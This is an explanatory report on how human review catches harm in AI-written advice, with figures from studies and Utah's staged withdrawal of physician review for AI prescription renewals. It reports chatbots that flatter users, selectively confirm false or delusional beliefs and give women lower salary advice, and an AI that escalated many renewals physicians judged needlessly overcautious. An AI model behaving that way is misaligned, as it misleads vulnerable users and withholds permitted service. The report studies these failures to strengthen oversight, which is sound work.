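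*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the evaluator knows the recipient's circumstances. The researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions on eight themes in health and personal finance, such as managing debt. The questions revealed nothing about the person asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

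The evaluator, OpenAI's language model o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in its instructions. The table gives the approximate scores.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 for health, 5 for finance |
| High | 5 | 3 |

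A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe", so the same answers went from safe to somewhat unsafe once o3 had the profile of a highly vulnerable client. The pattern held for all three models in both health and finance. But the researchers didn't compare o3's ratings with those of human experts. If o3 tends to mark down any advice to a client whose profile sounds vulnerable, that would produce the same pattern across all three models and both fields. The advice is plausibly less safe for highly vulnerable clients, but how much less is uncertain.

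Recipients could reduce the problem by saying more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular users per theme which of 14 personal facts they would be likely to mention, and asked ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average for health and 3.75 for finance, so people seem willing to mention most of what matters. When they added five such facts to the questions, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score that o3 gave without the profile.

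To detect this kind of harm, an operator has to check drafts against the recipient's circumstances. A reviewer at a clinic can open the patient's record, though the patient loses some privacy. A service that keeps no records can ask a few questions before the model writes anything. A publisher doesn't know who will read an article, but can test it against a set of invented readers, including some very vulnerable ones.

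### Unequal advice to different groups

A woman asks what salary to request for a new job, and the draft suggests $110,000. A man with the same qualifications asks the same question and gets $115,000. Both figures are within the normal range for the job, so a reviewer who sees only one of the drafts has no reason to change it.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for salary advice. The imaginary users were applying for junior or senior jobs in five fields in Denver, and stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The researchers asked each model each version of the question 30 times. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men, and mostly lower ones for refugees than for expatriates or migrants. When the researchers compared pairs of groups, such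 as men and women applying for the same job, 111 of the 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% level.

The same researchers had also told models to answer exam questions as a man, a woman or a member of another group. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between the models' scores showed a significant difference. An operator that tested its model only for differences in factual accuracy between groups would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

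Those models are old, but newer ones also give unequal advice, even when users don't state their gender. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to four models and indicated the candidate's gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap averaged $5,820 across the models, but it was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B.

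The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. They tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and help with relocation higher for men, although no candidate had mentioned children or a family. Born and colleagues describe such advice as "individually plausible yet systematically different". Many people want parental leave, so a reviewer couldn't object to a single list that puts it near the top.

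Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average preferences to someone who has expressed none is discrimination, even if the models are predicting what women and men tend to want. Such preferences are also a weak defence of the salary advice, since few people would prefer to open a negotiation with a lower figure. The study didn't test whether candidates follow the advice, so its effect on pay is unknown.

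### How many answers reveal a gap?

Suppose a model recommends $5,000 more for men than for women on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary) of $15,000 within each group. If the figures for both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman still gets a higher figure than a randomly chosen man about 41% of the time. A reviewer who saw only one such pair could easily conclude that the model favoured women.

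To detect the gap, someone has to compare averages over many answers. The number needed is approximately

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists (the significance level). The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the power). With these figures, the result is 2 × 7.84 × 9, or about 141 answers per group. The table shows how quickly this number grows as the gap shrinks.

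| Size of gap | Gap in standard deviations | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Largest salary gap for any model in Born and colleagues | 0.56 | about 50 |
| $5,000, with a standard deviation of $15,000 | 0.33 | about 141 |
| Smallest salary gap for any model in Born and colleagues | 0.14 | about 800 |

By the same formula, a study with 30 answers per group can detect only gaps of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so Sorokovikova and colleagues probably missed some smaller differences.

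An auditor can check for unequal advice with a paired audit, sending the model the same question twice and changing only the name or the stated group. Comparing the drafts sent to real recipients is less reliable, because the men and women who use a service may have different jobs and experience. Pairing also reduces the number of answers needed, since both answers in a pair concern the same job. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of $10,000, the auditor could detect an average gap of $5,000 with just over 30 pairs.

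The same method would work for advice on whether to see a doctor about chest pain or whether to contest a debt. Answers without figures take more effort, because someone has to sort them into categories before comparing them. If the audit finds a gap, reviewers can't correct it one draft at a time, because they can't tell which drafts are too low. The operator has to change the model or its instructions and then repeat the audit.

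### Agreement that builds up over a conversation

Language models tend towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a man suspects that a colleague is sabotaging him and asks a chatbot about it every day. One reply says that people sometimes delete files on purpose. Another describes how workplace sabotage usually happens, and a third explains how to keep a record of incidents. All of this is true, and a reviewer could reasonably approve each reply. But after a week, the man has read a lot that supports his suspicion and nothing about innocent explanations.

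*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a simulation of this process. The simulated users updated their beliefs perfectly rationally, yet a sycophantic chatbot could still make them confident in something false. This happened even when the chatbot was limited to true statements, because it could select the ones that suited the user. It also happened when the users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. Those users were more vulnerable to selected facts than to invented claims, possibly because selection is harder to detect.

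A simplified calculation shows how selected facts can mislead a rational person. Say the man starts 10% sure of the sabotage, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes the chatbot chose its facts impartially, and considers each one twice as likely to come up if he is right as if he is wrong. Each fact then doubles his odds, so after five facts they are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave other models these conversations up to a certain point and had a language model assess the next reply. In conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers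 included 350 earlier messages.

The result suggests that tests with short conversations underestimate the danger. It doesn't prove that the harm was invisible in a single exchange, because a reviewer could recognise many of these failures from the user's last message and the reply. The sample was small, and the assessing model was only about 78% accurate against human annotators. Newer models did better on some measures. GPT-5.4 showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of the replies tested for it, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o.

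Some replies are wrong only because of when they come. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who gradually developed psychosis. Four psychology students rated every reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the conversation as a clinical problem on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-4o did so only on day 22, and four other models never did. A reviewer can judge whether a suggestion to see a professional comes too early or too late only by reading the messages in order.

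A model that goes along with a false belief may also become less likely to intervene later. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with users in distress, some of whom also had delusions. When users had delusions, models that had accepted the user's premise for many turns in a row were less likely to direct the user to help (correlation −0.44). Some of this correlation could arise because some models are worse both at resisting delusions and at directing users to help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever confirmed a delusion.

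To check for these harms, reviewers need to assess the whole conversation. This matters for email as well as live chat, because if a different staff member approves each reply to a patient, possibly nobody reads the full exchange. Reviewers also need a rule that separates sympathy from agreement, since a reply can be kind to a frightened person without agreeing that the fear is justified. *FIGS* (2026), a test for language models, scores sympathy and agreement separately over several turns, but *CoMPASS* (2026) notes that most tests of sycophancy still use a single turn.

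Software can help by scoring each turn and showing the trend. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language increased over long simulated conversations, but giving the model a running score of that language reduced or reversed the increase. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (Anthropic's figures, quoted in Willison, 2026).

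### Safe advice that doesn't help

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, tested what happens after people get advice. The trial, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), began in July 2025 with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

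Participants in eight of the groups discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, while those in the ninth talked about hobbies or interests. Across the eight groups, GPT-4o's instructions varied in whether they emphasised safety, asked for specific advice, and included the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

An automatic filter checked every reply before the participant saw it. If it classed a reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one of these.

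This count leaves out any harmful replies the filter missed. The filter was 96% accurate in tests, but the researchers had removed examples that the experts rated too differently, so the tests left out some of the hardest cases. Still, a human reviewer would probably have found little to block.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The figure was 77.7% when GPT-4o had their personal details and 73.6% when it didn't. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60% followed even the advice with the most serious consequences. All these figures rely on participants' own reports, and some may have claimed to follow advice because they thought the researchers expected it.

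The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other topics into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. Such scores usually have a standard deviation near 1, so the difference was small. By the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, and well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level.

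Participants who followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, so the difference may reflect who chooses to follow advice. People who are ready to make changes in their lives might follow more advice and feel better anyway.

### What the trial does and does not show

The trial found no lasting benefit from discussing a problem with GPT-4o instead of discussing a hobby with it, but it didn't find that the advice injured anyone. In each group, about 6–8% of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or became clearly worse. The trial could still have missed a rare injury, because the hobby group had only about 240 people at the follow-up. By a rough calculation, it could reliably detect a rise from 7% to 12% or 13%, but not a much smaller one.

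Because the hobby group talked to the same chatbot, and most of them followed its suggestions too, the trial can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than no conversation, or worse than advice from a friend or a professional. Career advice may take more than three weeks to help, and a general well-being score could miss a practical success, such as finally booking a medical appointment. Each participant had only one short conversation, and the researchers didn't recruit people with mental illness, so the results are weak evidence about heavy use by vulnerable people.

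Even so, the trial shows why an operator can't assume its advice helps just because the advice is safe and people follow it. The operator can check by measuring people's outcomes and comparing them with those of a similar group that received something else. Such trials can also detect benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster among people with access to Flourish, a purpose-built well-being app, than in the control group. By contrast, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a month of conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health, although the conversations improved their mood at first.

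Most operators can't run a trial with thousands of people, but they can follow up a random sample of recipients. A debt advice service, for instance, could randomly send some clients its usual leaflet and others an AI-written answer that a reviewer has approved, then compare how many in each group miss a payment over the next six months. Missed payments would be a better measure than mood, because the advice is supposed to prevent them.

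## What happens to review as volume grows?

Every check described so far takes somebody's time, and a language model can write drafts much faster than an operator can hire people to read them. The number of harmful drafts that reach recipients depends on four quantities:

harmful drafts delivered = N × p × (1 − f × s)

If the model writes N drafts and the prevalence of harmful ones is p, it writes N × p harmful drafts. Reviewers read a fraction f of all drafts before delivery and recognise the harm in a fraction s of the harmful drafts they read (their catch rate), so they stop a share f × s of the harmful drafts.

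Suppose a service writes 10,000 drafts a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, are harmful. Its reviewers spend 90 seconds on each draft they read and catch a third of the harmful ones, about the same share as the primary care physicians caught in the simulation. Reading every draft takes 250 hours a day, which is about 31 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and about 33 harmful drafts still get through. If the reviewers read only a random 10%, they need 25 hours, and about 48 harmful drafts get through.

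Reviewers read for about 15 hours to stop one harmful draft. If the model made a tenth as many mistakes, they would read for 150 hours. As a model improves, its operator therefore has more incentive to cut back on review, although each harmful draft that gets through does as much damage as before.

An operator with only 25 hours for review could also spread them over all 10,000 drafts, at nine seconds each. This would stop more harmful drafts than the 10% sample if reviewers caught more than 3.3% of all the harmful drafts. Nine seconds may be enough to notice a threat or a slur, but it is hardly enough to notice a wrong dose or a missing warning. Fast reading is tempting even where it achieves almost nothing, because the operator can still truthfully say that a person looked at every draft.

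### Sampling at random or by risk

In sampled review, the operator chooses a fraction of the drafts, at random or by risk, for reviewers to read. If they read the sample after delivery, all 50 harmful drafts reach recipients. The operator can estimate from the sample how common harmful drafts are and use that estimate to improve the model, but the estimate will be too low if it ignores the catch rate. A random sample of 1,000 drafts would contain about five harmful ones, of which the reviewers would recognise one or two. Scaled up, that gives an estimate of about 17 harmful drafts a day instead of 50.

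Choosing drafts by risk can stop much more harm. Suppose an automatic filter flags 10% of drafts for review before delivery, and these contain 80% of the harmful ones. In the formula, f is then the share of *harmful* drafts that reviewers read, or 0.8. About 37 harmful drafts get through, nearly as few as with full review, though reviewers read only a tenth as many drafts. Harmful drafts would also make up 4% of what they read instead of 0.5%, which might help them stay alert.

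The gain from sampling by risk depends on how well the filter detects harmful drafts. In the Johns Hopkins study, the language models that looked for incomplete medical answers did little better than chance, and a filter like that would put only about 10% of the harmful drafts in front of a reviewer. Sampling by risk also makes prevalence harder to estimate, because nobody reads the drafts that the filter passed. To find out how many of those are harmful, an operator also has to read a random sample of them.

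### How common are harmful drafts?

The result depends heavily on p, and published estimates vary widely. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues had physicians assess the answers that four chatbots gave to 222 questions about primary care. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models date from 2024, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for current ones.

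At the other extreme, researchers in the UK trial of personal advice judged 0.09% of replies potentially harmful. The table applies the formula to 10,000 drafts a day and a catch rate of one third.

| Prevalence | Harmful drafts a day | Delivered with full review | Delivered with 10% random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (highest rate in Draelos and colleagues) | 1,300 | 867 | 1,257 |
| 5% (lowest rate in Draelos and colleagues) | 500 | 333 | 483 |
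| 0.5% (the example above) | 50 | 33 | 48 |
| 0.09% (UK trial) | 9 | 6 | about 9 |

The top and bottom rows both come from GPT-4o, yet the rates differ by a factor of more than 100. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since a wrong answer about a sick child is more dangerous than one about a dull job. Another part comes from how the replies were counted. The physicians assessed every answer, while the UK researchers read only the replies that a filter had flagged, and many chat replies are too short to contain much advice. An operator therefore has to measure p for its own service, with its own definition of harm, rather than look up a figure for its model.

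A better model doesn't guarantee fewer harmful drafts either, because operators tend to use better models more. Suppose a service writes 1,000 drafts a day and 5% are harmful. A better model later cuts that to 0.5%, but the service now writes 10,000 drafts a day, so it still produces 50 harmful ones. If it only has enough staff to read 1,000, reviewers go from reading every draft to reading 10% of them. The number of harmful drafts delivered each day then rises from 33 to 48, even though each recipient's risk is much lower because there are ten times as many recipients.

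### Does more output have to mean worse output?

Evidence from programming suggests that volume can grow quickly without a visible drop in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

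This suggests that review need not break down under a heavier load. But if the share of changes that are reverted stays constant, doubling the number of changes still doubles the number reverted, just as doubling N in the formula doubles the harm if nothing else changes. The measure also includes only faults that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing.

These results are also hard to transfer from code to advice. Developers can run code, and automatic tests can check every change, however many there are. Faulty code stays in place until someone fixes it, so colleagues and customers keep running into it, and the firm can then undo the change. Advice about leftovers or debt has no such tests, and the operator usually doesn't see the recipient act on it. Someone who eats leftover rice on bad advice can't undo that. If an operator doubled its output of advice and complaints per answer didn't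 rise, it would therefore learn much less than this firm did.

### Utah's plan to reduce review in stages

The operator of a prescription service in Utah plans to withdraw human review in stages. Patients can ask a chatbot made by the company Doctronic to renew a prescription, such as one for a blood-pressure drug. The patient confirms their identity, photographs the label or the bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in their health. The software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either renews it for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot.

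Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Doctronic needed a temporary exemption from the state. The service went live in January 2026. Its reviewers check a decision and a short interview instead of a written answer. Their task is narrower than most review of advice, because a licensed clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, and the reviewer judges only whether they are still right for the patient.

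Accounts of the pilot differ on how long physicians must check renewals in advance. Dinsmore says they check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then sample about 10%. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello, gives the figure as the first 250 patients. Healthesystems also gives 250 patients and adds a second phase in which physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

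The contract resolves most of this. Its published title is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Part 3C of Schedule B sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
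| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, the company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

Mello and Healthesystems therefore describe the original rule correctly. The state later changed it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 of its prescriptions, and only if the office approves. Dinsmore's count fits the amended rule. The office lists no change to phase two, so the 10% sample in some accounts seems to belong to phase three. It is unclear whether the 1,000 cases in phase two are also counted separately for each group.

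The amendment makes phase one considerably longer. The formulary, the list of drugs that the AI may renew, sorts them into groups such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. With nine groups, for example, physicians would check 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. Commonly used groups would leave phase one first, while a group that few patients need might stay there for a long time.

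The original text counts patients, but the amended rule counts prescriptions, which makes the threshold slightly easier to reach. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may go to far fewer than 250 people.

### What changes after phase one

Only phase one includes review before delivery. From phase two on, f is zero, so a wrong renewal goes to the pharmacy without being reviewed first.

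Later review can still prevent some of the harm, because many drug problems develop over days or weeks. A physician who notices a dangerous interaction the next morning can phone the patient after a dose or two. In phase three, a monthly review might find the same mistake only after the patient has finished a 30-day supply. Physicians then read at most 10% of renewals, so they will miss at least nine out of ten mistakes unless something else reveals them.

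The agreement provides for other checks that don't shrink as volume grows. The software must escalate complicated or contradictory cases. A language model reviews all patient conversations. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to one of the company's doctors. But a pharmacist won't necessarily know that a patient has missed a blood test or developed a new symptom, and the patient may not realise that either matters.

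Doctronic wants less review for the reason the formula suggests. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded the company with Pavelle, envisions AI taking over enough routine work for doctors to manage thousands more patients than they can today. They could do that only if they stopped checking every decision.

### The first results

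In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Where it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. A second physician looked at the remaining cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two approved. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

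| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Their employer needed high agreement to move to phase two, though this doesn't mean they were dishonest. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

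The 97% figure deserves more suspicion than the 91%. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had not approved, but it doesn't mention a second review of the approved ones. The second review could therefore only raise the rate of agreement with the AI. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and queried 9% of them, the same share the first physicians queried, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. That figure is hypothetical, and it would be higher if both doctors queried the same cases, as they might well do when they work for the same company. Still, the choice of which cases to check twice could affect the agreement rate more than the AI's performance does.

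The physicians could also agree with the AI when it was wrong. They saw its recommendation before they decided, so some of the 91% agreement may reflect automation bias. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, a physician who read the interview might not have thought of it either, and the case would count as an agreement.

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians who didn't agree with the AI wanted more information, such as laboratory results, but were not necessarily convinced that the renewal was wrong. In most of these cases, the second physician thought the extra information unnecessary. The first physician may have been too careful, or the second too lenient, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

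In *Healthcare AI*, slides for Utah's medical board, state officials noted that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This agreement is encouraging if physicians' judgement is the standard, but it can't show whether the AI is better than a typical physician.

Physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations unnecessary. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state as saying that overcaution is welcome in a new system and that it is in no hurry to see less of it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more cases. This would save patients time, but the system would differ somewhat from the one the physicians tested. The newly approved cases would be ones it previously escalated as doubtful, where mistakes are presumably most likely.

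### The objections and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They said patients who keep renewing without that judgement may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

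Two national organisations later raised similar concerns. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork, pointing out that a patient may have overdue laboratory work or have started another medicine. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

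The state replied to the board within a day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials refused to suspend the pilot. They argued that it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI carries out a full assessment before each renewal, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

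The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one if the physicians' review works. It is a much weaker defence of the whole plan, because phases two and three remove the safeguard it relies on. The officials did say that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each step. However, part 3C lists what the company must measure, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no minimum figures.

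For its newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few minor conditions, the state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians before review can move to after delivery. Whether Doctronic's recommendations would meet that threshold depends on how second opinions are counted, since the agreement rate could be 91% or 97%.

Doctronic's strongest argument, made in the proposal that forms part of the agreement, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions may be more careful than a busy clinic, even if it falls short of what the board considers proper care. The first results can't show whether this is true, because they compare the AI with Doctronic's reviewers and not with the patients' usual clinics.

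The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' health records. A physician with access might see the missing laboratory result instead of having to ask for it. The slides for the medical board list better requirements for records and outside validation of the company's data among the changes to the pilot.

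TechTarget reports that Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after its approval and faces less scrutiny than it did the first time. She is a member of the state's advisory group on AI in healthcare, according to the slides.

### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

The pilot was still in phase one in July 2026, although ABC News reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement ran for 12 months, until October, and any extension needed the state's approval. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running. It is not clear whether any group of medications has reached phase two.

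Utah has also extended the approach to riskier tasks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three pilots, including one that lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. These newer treatment pilots have stricter rules than Doctronic's. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and later reviews must sample at least 10% of cases. If a severe adverse event occurs, the service must return to full physician review. This last rule is valuable because it lets the state restore review quickly, while most such plans only describe how to reduce it.

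The state also posted a draft law on 24 November that defines review strictly. A clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and be able to change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the exclusions include checking a sample, checking after delivery, and review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time to judge them. Reading 10,000 drafts at nine seconds each would presumably not count either. By this definition, phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review, and could continue only under a temporary agreement with the state like the present one.

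### What can 250 clean cases prove?

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate.

Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in a share r of cases, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%:

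(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after 250 cases without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, 250 cases in a row without one would happen less than one time in 20.

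The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed every mistake. If reviewers catch only a share s, a mistake appears in the record with probability r × s, and the limit becomes

r ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If reviewers catch one third of serious mistakes, 250 clean cases are compatible with a serious mistake in up to 3.6% of renewals. The physicians in Utah may do better or worse, since the one-third figure comes from a different task. A reviewer who approved everything unread would also report 250 clean cases, so the record is weak evidence of safety until somebody measures the catch rate.

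| Cases without a known mistake | Highest plausible rate if reviewers catch everything | Highest plausible rate if they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

These figures are upper limits, so the true rate after 250 clean cases might be zero. But an operator that wants to be confident of fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 needs 3,000 clean cases with reviewers who catch every serious mistake, or 9,000 with reviewers who catch a third. Phases one and two of the original plan would have provided 1,250.

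Finding one serious mistake in 250 cases, instead of none, raises the upper limit on the rate of serious mistakes from 1.2% to about 1.9%, assuming reviewers catch everything.

The rule also shows why it made sense to count each group of medications separately. If all renewals had been counted together, only ten of the first 250 might have been for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Even if reviewers found no errors in those ten, the error rate for anticoagulants could plausibly be as high as 26%, however well the AI handled the other 240. (The shortcut of 3/n would give 30%, because it is less accurate for small samples.) With 250 prescriptions in each group, the limit is 1.2% for every group, including anticoagulants.

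Even a long clean record applies only to the system that produced it. If Doctronic retunes its AI to escalate less, or replaces the underlying model, the state can learn less about the new version from the earlier cases. Patients may change too. People who try an AI service in its first months could be younger or healthier than those who come later, and a mistake that is rare among them might be common among 80-year-olds who take six medicines.

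By then, phase three's monthly sample may be the service's only way to detect a problem. Suppose it handles 10,000 renewals a month and 0.5% of them, or 50, are seriously wrong. If physicians read 5% of all renewals and catch a third of the serious errors in those they read, there is a 43% chance that they find none in a given month. Reading 10% reduces this to 19%. A month in which they find no errors would therefore be weak evidence that there was no problem.

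A smaller service faces a worse problem, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases physicians read, not the percentage. At 300 renewals a month, a 5–10% sample contains only 15 to 30 cases. Even if reviewers never miss a mistake and find none in 30 cases, nearly one renewal in ten could still contain one. A small service would learn much more by setting a minimum number of cases to read each month, even if that meant reading all of them.

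## What makes review work better?

An operator can stop more errors by having reviewers read more drafts, and by changing what reviewers see, who reads alongside them and how it tests them. One of the most detailed attempts to build an AI system around review is g-AMIE, which Google researchers tested in 2025.

### An AI that holds back its advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and works out what might be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version, g-AMIE, that interviews the patient but leaves the advice to a physician. This avoids the main obstacle to review in live chat, which is that patients need the next question within seconds. They can wait longer for a diagnosis.

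The process has four steps:

1. **Interview.** A model asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to decide between them. It then summarises what it has learned and invites corrections.
2. **Filter.** Before the patient sees each reply, a second model checks it for individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts.
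3. **Draft.** Software writes a note for the physician and a message for the patient. The note has the four parts that doctors commonly use: what the patient reports, what anyone has measured, the likely diagnoses, and the plan.
4. **Review.** The physician edits the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers designed the review screen with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the full interview on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right, so the physician can check the note against what the patient said. In one case, the note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore listed an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who saw only the note would have had no reason to doubt it.

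To test the system, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians independently rated the work before and after review.

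| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
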